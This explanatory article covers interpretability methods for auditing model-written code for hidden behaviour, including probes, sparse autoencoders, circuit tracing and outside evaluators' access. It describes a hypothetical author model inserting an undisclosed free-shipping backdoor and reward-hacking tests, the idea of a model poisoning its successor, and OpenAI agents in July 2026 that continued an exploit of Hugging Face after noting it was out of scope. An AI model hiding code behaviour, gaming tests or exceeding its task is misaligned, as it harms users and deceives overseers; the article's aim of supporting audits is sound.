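# Interpretability and the audit of model-written code for hidden behaviour

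## What has to be audited, and with what access

Interpretability is the study of what a machine-learning model computes internally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for understanding a network, which is whether knowledge of its mechanisms lets a person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. One such goal is auditing, which means checking whether a model, or something a model has made, does anything undisclosed. Code is an obvious thing to audit, because models now write a great deal of it and people routinely run code they have not read.

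Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers now ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune's (2026) account of the same report. Katelyn Lesse, who heads Anthropic's platform engineering team, told a conference that by October Claude was writing all of the team's code. The engineers design the systems and check the results, and agents already repair tests without human involvement, according to a Chinese-language report, *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026). Share of lines is a crude measure, because some lines matter far more than others. But if engineers ship eight times as much code and the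 company neither adds reviewers nor automates review, each line gets an eighth of the attention.

### Hidden behaviour and honest bugs

Suppose a parcel company asks a model to write the function that prices a shipment. The model that writes the code under audit is the *author model*. It delivers this:

```python
def shipping_price(weight_kg, zone, account):
    if account == "4471920385":
        return 0.00
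    return BASE[zone] + PER_KG[zone] * weight_kg
```

As the company wanted, the last line looks up a base fee for the destination and adds a rate per kilogram. The two lines above it let one customer ship for free. Nobody asked for them, and the model's summary of its work does not mention them. This is a *hidden behaviour*: under some conditions, code or a model does something that its user was not told about and would object to. The *trigger* is the input or circumstance under which the behaviour appears, here the account number. If a person or a training process tied the behaviour to that trigger, it is a *backdoor*.

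Now change one line:

```python
def shipping_price(weight_kg, zone, account):
    if account == "":
        return 0.00
    return BASE[zone] + PER_KG[zone] * weight_kg
```

Every customer who checks out as a guest now gets free shipping. The company would object to this too, and would probably lose more money from it. But the author likely wanted the function to return something harmless while the order form was still blank, and overlooked the guests. This is an honest bug, and the author had nothing to disclose, because nothing in the making of the code was aimed at giving guests free shipping.

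The two functions have the same shape, so the difference between them lies mostly outside the code. A reader can guess at it, but the guess can be wrong in both directions. The ten-digit account number looks deliberate because nobody types a particular one by accident and it benefits one party, but account 4471920385 might be the company's own returns depot, exempted by an attachment to the specification. The empty string looks like a mistake because programmers mishandle empty strings every day, but an author who wanted free shipping might choose the blank account because it would pass for a mistake.

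Ordinary testing is far more likely to catch the guest bug than the backdoor. The guest bug will show up on the first day of business. There are ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a million test orders with random account numbers have about one chance in ten thousand of triggering the backdoor.

### In the code, in the writing, in the weights

Suppose the auditor reads the function and finds no odd branch. The code could still have a hidden behaviour that comes from choices the author model made while writing it. Say the company's test suite contains twelve sample orders, and the model writes a lookup table that returns the right price for those twelve and a rough formula for everything else. This is *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the tests or the score without doing the intended task. Each line may be defensible on its own, since programmers often use lookup tables for good reasons.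 But the model left its reason for including this table out of its report. The evidence for that reason is in the record of the session and in what the model computed during it.

Hidden behaviour could also exist in the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, as a disposition the model has never acted on. Training might have left the author model disposed to insert the free account whenever it works in one particular courier's repository. If nobody has yet asked it to work there, there is no bad code to read and no bad session to replay. The trigger in this case is in the text the model receives, whereas in the first snippet it was in a customer's order.

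The remedies for the code and the model also differ. A programmer can repair the function by deleting the free-account branch, but this doesn't change the model, which may write the same branch again.

### Thompson's compiler

Code also passes through other software before it runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a Turing Award lecture, is the classic demonstration of why this matters. It concerns a compiler, the program that translates the source code people read into the binary code a machine executes.

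Thompson first altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted a second valid password that Thompson knew. Anybody who read the compiler's source would have noticed. But the C compiler is itself written in C, so the old version compiles each new one. Thompson therefore added another alteration: when the compiler recognised that it was compiling a compiler, it inserted both alterations into the result. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and deleted the alterations from the source. From then on, the altered binary compiled clean compiler source into another altered binary. The login program stayed compromised, in Thompson's words, "with no trace in source anywhere".

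Thompson first gives a harmless example of the step that seems like a trick. To add a symbol for the vertical tab to the compiler, a programmer has to state once that it means character number 11. After one compilation, the binary contains that fact, and the source can define the symbol in terms of itself.

The online notes *Trusting Trust* report that Thompson actually built his compiler backdoor. Reading the source would not have revealed it. A colleague in another department discovered it after noticing that the compiler's binary grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because of a sloppy error in the backdoor.

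The parcel company could therefore find nothing wrong in `shipping_price` and still charge the wrong price, because an altered compiler, or an altered library that the function relies on, could put the free account back. A later technique, diverse double-compiling, uses a second, independent compiler to expose an attack like Thompson's. Models raise a loosely similar problem. Their weights, like Thompson's binary, can hold a behaviour that no document states, and models now help to build their successors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists, among other dangers, that a misaligned model inside an AI company might try to poison its successor. Thompson's compiler copied its alterations exactly, but a model would have to pass on a disposition through training, which is much less reliable.

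Thompson's subtitle asks how far one should trust "a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses". That is one of two claims an audit may make. Write *B*(*x*) for "the behaviour appears on input *x*". The claim that the behaviour occurs is then

∃*x* *B*(*x*),

and the claim that no such behaviour occurs is

∀*x* ¬*B*(*x*).

A single order from account 4471920385 is enough to show that the function has the hidden behaviour. To show that the function has no hidden behaviour, an auditor must specify which behaviours they are ruling out and argue that none occurs for any possible order, including orders nobody has tried. Ruling out a disposition in the model's weights is much harder, because the argument must cover every text that anyone could give the model.

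### How a model produces a line of code

Developers design a training process that adjusts a model's weights, rather than writing the weights as a program. They are "sort of growing" the model, as Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research put it in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The resulting weights have no comments or variable names. The overall architecture, however, is known exactly, and nearly all current language models share its outline, called the transformer.

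A transformer writes one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a few digits or punctuation marks. The model turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. Its other part consists of *neurons*, small units that each respond to some pattern in the vector. Both parts add their results to the vector and leave the rest of it in place, so the vector works as a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. In the simplest form, with **x** for the stream at one position, a layer computes

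**x** ← **x** + attention(**x**, earlier positions)

**x** ← **x** + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ **v**ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = σ(**w**ᵢ · **x**).

Here **w**ᵢ is the pattern neuron *i* responds to, σ is a function that lets strong matches through and damps weak ones, and **v**ᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream when it is active. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The vectors **w**ᵢ and **v**ᵢ are weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. The stream **x** and the values *a*ᵢ are *activations*, numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

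After the author model has written `if account == "`, a closing quotation mark leads to the guest bug and the digits 447 lead to the backdoor. Whatever makes 447 likely must come from the weights or from the text so far, such as a customer's message containing the number, and either way it must pass through the activations to reach the output. This is the basic reason to think that someone who reads activations could catch what a reader of the code would miss.

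The activations depend only on the weights and the text, so anyone who has both can recompute them months later, apart from small rounding differences. An auditor who has the weights and the finished function, but not the prompt and the session that led to it, can only find out what the model computes when it reads the function, which may differ from what it computed when it wrote it.

### The instruments

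A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. An auditor might collect some functions that treat one account specially and others that don't, run them through a model, and train a probe to tell the two sets apart. Because a probe needs labelled examples, it finds only properties that someone thought to look for.

Sharkey and colleagues contrast this approach, which starts from a concept and looks for it in the network, with reverse engineering, which takes the network apart and then asks what the parts do. Neurons are the obvious parts. The trouble, as the review reports, is that researchers had found single neurons responding to several different kinds of thing. Much of the field therefore works with *features*, directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable concepts. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that finds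 candidates for them. Training pushes it to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

**x** ≈ **b** + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ **d**ⱼ, with nearly all *f*ⱼ equal to zero,

where **b** is a constant, **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j* and *f*ⱼ is its strength on the text at hand. A person or another model then looks at the texts on which a feature is strong and gives it a name, such as "hard-coded identifier". The name is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong.

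An *attribution graph* shows which features or neurons contributed to one output on one prompt, and which others they acted through. If the output is the token 447, the graph might run from an account number in a support ticket, through a feature for exceptions to a rule, to that token. A different prompt needs a new graph.

Two further tools put activations into words. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is a linear map from an activation in the middle of the network to the words it makes the model more likely to say. The map is based on Jacobians, which are tables of the rates at which each output of a function changes as each input changes. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, is a pair of models. One describes an activation in ordinary sentences, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description contains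 real information about the activation, but individual sentences in it may still be wrong.

All of these can mislead in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes detect correlations in the activations, which need not be the variables the network actually uses. The probe for special accounts may respond to any long number between quotation marks, because long numbers were common in one training set and rare in the other. The auditor has to intervene to find out. *Ablation* removes an internal component. If the model then stops writing the free-account branch when given the same prompt, the component mattered. *Steering* strengthens a feature. If doing this on a harmless prompt makes such branches appear, the feature can produce them. However, other components may take over for an ablated one, and heavy steering can push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

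Whether the auditor needs causal evidence depends on the claim. Correlations are enough to flag suspicious functions for a human to read, provided they hold up on new code. But the auditor needs an intervention to support a claim that the author model wrote a branch *because of* something.

Researchers also have to test the auditing instruments, and they do this with a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In an *auditing game*, one team plants the behaviour and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results of these and all other tests of models, because the model may behave better during a test than elsewhere.

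### Who can look at what

*Black-box* access means the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* access adds its weights and activations. An audit of model-written code can have three levels of access: the code alone, the code with transcripts of the model writing it, and the weights and activations of the model that wrote it.

Anyone who receives code has only the code to audit, but they can run the function, test it, and give it to a *reviewer model*, a second model that reads the code and whose internals they can inspect. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can use a white-box reviewer, and ready-made interpretability tools exist for some of these models. VandeHei and Allen describe a Google DeepMind release from December 2025 as the largest open set of such tools so far. A reviewer's activations are evidence about the code it reads, but they provide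 little evidence about why the author model wrote that code and none about what the author model would write for somebody else.

Transcripts record the prompt, the commands the model ran, its drafts, and sometimes its *chain of thought*, the text in which it reasons before it answers. They can be very revealing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Investigators later found that one agent had written in its reasoning, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", and had then decided to continue. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

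A company that uses a coding agent can keep its own logs. Outside evaluators get the unedited chain of thought by agreement with the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave several organisations direct access to it during the testing of GPT-5, and that it reviews and approves what outside assessors publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reports in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it use their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought in early 2026. METR (2026) again had the raw reasoning when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

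Until recently, only the laboratories' own staff had access to the weights of the leading closed models. Pressure to widen access has also come from inside the laboratories. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see. The two companies have taken different approaches.

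On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. One category is information about model architecture, which could be a problem for an interpretability audit because white-box findings are hard to describe without saying something about the architecture.

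OpenAI's programme is more piecemeal. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own assignment. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the plainly white-box assignment, in which its researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It gets transcripts, monitoring records, and samples from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will spend four months on questions including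 whether training rewards subversion, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and a large number of past transcripts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

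The restriction that matters most for code may be that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although its full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research had argued in September that some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before its release.

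## Explaining how a model writes a piece of code

Researchers can explain almost completely how a small model chooses one token of Python if they trained the model to be easy to interpret and the choice is simple, such as which quotation mark closes a string. For a large commercial model, they can explain part of how it chose one token on one prompt. Neither kind of explanation covers a whole function, let alone several hours of work by a coding agent.

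An auditor may not need to explain the whole function, though. In `shipping_price`, nearly everything depends on whether the author model continues `if account == "` with 447 or with a second quotation mark, so the auditor can ask why it wrote 447.

### Tracing one token

The usual way to approach a question like this is *circuit tracing*. A *circuit* is a small set of a network's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simpler of several methods for finding a circuit, which works directly on neurons.

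The auditor starts by turning the question into a number. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*. Let

*m* = logit(447) − logit(").

If *m* is 2.3, the model is about ten times as likely to write 447 as the quotation mark. The auditor then divides that 2.3 among the neurons. The explanation depends on which alternative the auditor compares with 447. If they chose the first digits of another account, they would learn why the model favoured this customer over the other, but perhaps nothing about why it favoured a customer at all.

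Dividing up the 2.3 is hard because a transformer isn't linear, so two neurons can have an effect together that neither has alone. The auditor therefore builds a *replacement model* that is good for this one prompt. They run the real model and record how much each position draws on each earlier one, how much each layer rescales the stream, and how far each neuron's gate opens. Then they hold those values constant. What remains is close to a chain of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. It gives the same output as the real model on this prompt, but each neuron now has a fixed rate of exchange with *m*. The neuron's share of the credit is

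attribution(*v*) = *v*(*x*) × ∂*m*/∂*v*,

where *v*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on the prompt *x*, and ∂*m*/∂*v* is the amount by which *m* rises for each unit of activation. A neuron with activation 3 and a rate of 0.5 contributes 1.5 of the 2.3. If the auditor has a second prompt *x*′ to compare, such as the same session with the account number deleted from a support ticket, they use the change *v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*′) in place of *v*(*x*). Where two varying quantities multiply each other inside a layer, the method gives each of them half the credit, so that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total.

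A single backward pass through the network, the calculation also used in training, gives the rates for all the neurons. Replacing *m* with a later neuron's activation gives the strength of the connection between two neurons. The auditor keeps only the components with the largest attributions and labels them by looking at texts on which they are strongly active.

The result is a hypothesis, and the auditor has to go back to the real model to test it. *Mean ablation* fixes a neuron at its average over many texts, which is safer than setting it to zero because zero may be a value the neuron rarely takes. Write *m*(∅) for the result when the auditor ablates every neuron in this way. Two scores then describe the circuit:

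faithfulness = [*m*(circuit alone) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(∅)]

completeness = [*m*(everything but the circuit) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(whole model) − *m*(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the job alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't do the job without it. (Lower is better for completeness, confusingly.)

Arora and colleagues tried this on grammar rather than code. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and handle harder patterns such as "The secretaries near the cars". They found their circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, which takes two steps. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate step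 from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. An auditor of code would want to find this kind of intermediate step, which affects the output but which the model never writes down.

### The code features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Most earlier circuit tracing used learned features rather than neurons. The sparse autoencoder that supplies such features has a short training objective. For an activation **x**, it computes the strength of each feature as

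*f*ⱼ = max(0, **e**ⱼ · **x** + *c*ⱼ)

and adds up the feature directions **d**ⱼ in those proportions, plus a constant, to get the reconstruction **x̂**. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to make the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ‖**d**ⱼ‖

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every active feature, which pushes most of the *f*ⱼ to zero, and λ sets the price. The length ‖**d**ⱼ‖ is there to close a loophole. Without it, the autoencoder could halve every strength, double every direction, and get the same reconstruction for half the charge.

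In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained autoencoders like this on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest had 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

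One of the three code features the researchers found, a *code error* feature, activated at the misspelt variable in `return left + rihgt`. It did so in Python, C and Scheme, but not when somebody asking for street directions wrote "turn rihgt". It also activated at division by zero and at calls with invalid arguments. The researchers then *clamped* the feature, holding it at a chosen value regardless of the text. When they set it to three times its usual maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug and, with a slightly different prompt, rewrote the function without the bug.

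Researchers found the *unsafe code* feature by looking for features that separated secure from vulnerable examples. When they clamped it to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a string, causing a buffer overflow, and never freed the memory. The *backdoor* feature activated on discussions of backdoors. It also activated on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Clamping this feature made the model write code that opened a network port and sent the user's input there, with helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`.

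That variable name should make an auditor cautious, because a model hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to label it. The feature seems to track the *idea* of a backdoor, so it might be just as active while a model writes a security lecture. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and they say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety. They did show, on a model that is now several generations old, that such features exist and affect what the model writes.

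They also found that the most active features are often not the ones that most affect the answer. In one example, Sonnet correctly named the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features on that prompt were among the ten whose ablation had the largest effect on the answer, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. An auditor who lists only the active features would therefore mostly list features that have little effect on the output.

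A feature's name can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that activated when a model read a question about the colour of grass. Both seemed to represent "green", based on the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature represented green as a number in colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

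They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of lookalike features and asked which feature in each group would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature, which are what people usually use to choose a label. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. So if a feature labelled "hard-coded identifier" appears in the graph for 447, the auditor should ablate it to check its effect before reporting it.

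### A closing quotation mark, worked in full

OpenAI researchers have instead tried training models to be easier to interpret from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can therefore read from and write to only a few *channels*, the individual numbers that make up the residual stream.

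They wrote twenty tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of components that still did it well, they learned an on-off switch for every component. Switching a component off fixed its activation at its average value (mean ablation). The same switch settings applied to every prompt in a task, so the circuit explains how the model does the task in general, whereas an attribution graph explains a single output.

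One task is to close a string. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. The model reads `("` as one token and must now write either `")` or `')`.

In the earliest layer, two neurons respond to the opening token. One is a quote detector, positive for both `("` and `('`. The other is a quote-type classifier, positive for `("` and negative for `('`.

Later, in layer 10, an attention head fetches the answer. An attention head compares a number at the current position, the *query*, with a number at each earlier position, the *key*, and copies more of the *value* from positions where they match well. In general these are short vectors, but in this circuit one channel of each is enough. The quote detector supplies the key, the classifier supplies the value, and the query is a positive constant. In symbols,

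α*ⱼ* = exp(*q* *k*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*q* *k*ᵢ), and output = Σⱼ α*ⱼ* *v*ⱼ.

In an example with invented numbers, *q* is 8, the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double quotation mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets a weight of 2,981 / (2,981 + 9), or about 0.997, and the head's output is +0.997. If the string opened with a single mark, the output would be −0.997. The last weights in the circuit raise the logit for `")` when the output is positive and the logit for `')` when it is negative.

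The whole circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and the model still closes strings almost perfectly when the researchers ablate everything else. Across their tasks, ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the network as a whole, including the 9 that close strings, and the larger number matters more for an audit. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour has no examples of the trigger, but with only 41 connections they might be able to list them all and work out what the components are for. In a second circuit, which counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

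Researchers found a flaw in the bracket circuit by understanding how it works. To choose between `]` and `]]`, the model averages an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far and writes `]]` if the average is high enough. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, but in forty tokens they average 0.05, which is less than a single bracket in ten. So a long nested list should make the model close too few brackets, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make it close too many. Both errors occurred, and the long-list error also appeared in ordinary dense models of similar ability. This meets Sharkey and colleagues' test for understanding a network, since the researchers used the mechanism to predict behaviour on new inputs. They also found something like a trigger, though not a malicious one, without searching through inputs.

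Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models that predict text equally well, but the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same capability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day per circuit.

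A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including a sparse coding transformer from Gao and colleagues' work, can be explained individually. This is not true of dense models, which is a problem for auditors because the models that write commercial code are not sparse in this way.

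Gao and colleagues may have found a way to connect the two. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps called *bridges* that translate activations between them at each layer. When they flipped the quote-type channel in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line should end in a colon, worked less well. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important subject, such as deception. The dense model in these tests had only four layers, so it is far less capable than a model that could write `shipping_price`.

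### The dispute over neurons

Auditors would not need sparse training or autoencoders if the neurons in ordinary models were already interpretable. For years, most of the field thought these neurons were not. Templeton and colleagues compared random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with random features and found that the neurons were much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. The standard explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

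In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a *pole*. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's view, a neuron that looks muddled has usually developed through steps that make sense. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

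Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements, but only for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sub-networks, the model's loss (prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a model used the descriptions to simulate how strongly neurons fire, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing them. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

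Researchers disagree partly about where in a model to look. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the Bible and password cracking. In both cases it adds the word "John", because the fourth Gospel is attributed to John and one cracking tool is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they compared neurons before and after finetuning to find planted behaviour.

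The sharpest reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026). The group took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within it. As dense models grow, the share of neurons they must keep falls, from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family, but the number rises, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 to about 286,000 in the largest. The number also rises in the other three dense families, sixfold in Qwen3 but only 1.4-fold in Granite. The group also points out that Goodfire's figure leaves out a sub-network that is always on. When that sub-network is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though ranking all the neurons together lowers the share it needs to 12%. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90%.

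These findings are compatible, because most neurons may have a short description even if an account of one token needs hundreds of thousands of neurons. The figure of 286,000 also does not refute the 200-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found. They studied a single contrast, "is" against "are", and held everything else at its average, while the reply's figure comes from requiring predictions across ordinary text to survive almost intact. An auditor who asks about a specific contrast, such as 447 against a quotation mark, is closer to the situation Arora and colleagues studied.

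An auditor should be more concerned that nearly all these figures are averages over ordinary text. A behaviour that appears for one account in ten billion adds almost nothing to average loss, so an explanation could omit it and still pass Goodfire's test. In a model with a million neurons, 2–4% of poles would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles that nobody understands.

Directions in the residual stream also have problems. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that networks compress concepts into overlapping directions in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is applied, and two vectors whose sum steers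 towards a third, unrelated task. If adding a direction makes free-account branches appear, the auditor has learned what that direction does at that strength but can't assume it means the same thing at half the strength.

### Where the explanation runs out

Learned features never explain all of a model's activations. At 65% of variance explained, as much as a third of the activation may be missing, and researchers have to carry it through the graph as an unlabelled error term. The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that if one replaces a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Autoencoders have changed since then, but Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries,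 and a single customer's account number is an extremely rare concept. Working with neurons avoids the error term because they are the model's own parts, and this is probably the best argument for them.

Attention is a separate gap in the explanation, and using neurons does not close it. The replacement model holds attention constant, so a graph might show that the digits 447 came from a support ticket without showing why the model drew on that ticket rather than on the price list. If the model has a backdoor, that reason could be what an auditor most needs to know. In the quotation-mark circuit, by contrast, the researchers could explain the key and the query as well as the value. According to Gao and colleagues, Anthropic's attribution graphs for production models do not fully explain attention patterns, and later work has made only partial progress because many attention heads act together.

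The same constants tie a graph to its prompt. With a different ticket, the gates and attention weights change, and the auditor has to trace again. Anthropic's researchers looked for connections between features that hold across all prompts, but these were too noisy to give clean circuits. A graph can therefore support a claim that something happened on one input, and it has little to offer on the inputs nobody traced. (Somebody could also feed the graphs to a classifier that predicts whether code is correct, which would not require understanding them.)

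Long sessions take more work to audit because a coding agent that writes 100,000 tokens makes 100,000 choices, each with its own graph. The reason for exempting an account may be in a note the agent wrote an hour earlier. The auditor also has to suspect a token before tracing it.

After OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, according to Henry (2026). *Unread, Not Unreadable* also notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" appear nowhere in METR's 91 pages on the incident or in OpenAI's 51. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Without the weights, nobody can recompute the activations. Henry partly blames the immaturity of interpretability tools and cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote that most of these tools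 struggle with "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought".

### Two teams change direction

That remark comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), in which the DeepMind team announced that it had largely given up on reverse-engineering models completely. Over the previous year, the team had moved from this "ambitious reverse-engineering" to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress by experiment. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example, which addressed a practical problem in testing a current model.

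Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to affect safety within about 18 months, especially monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

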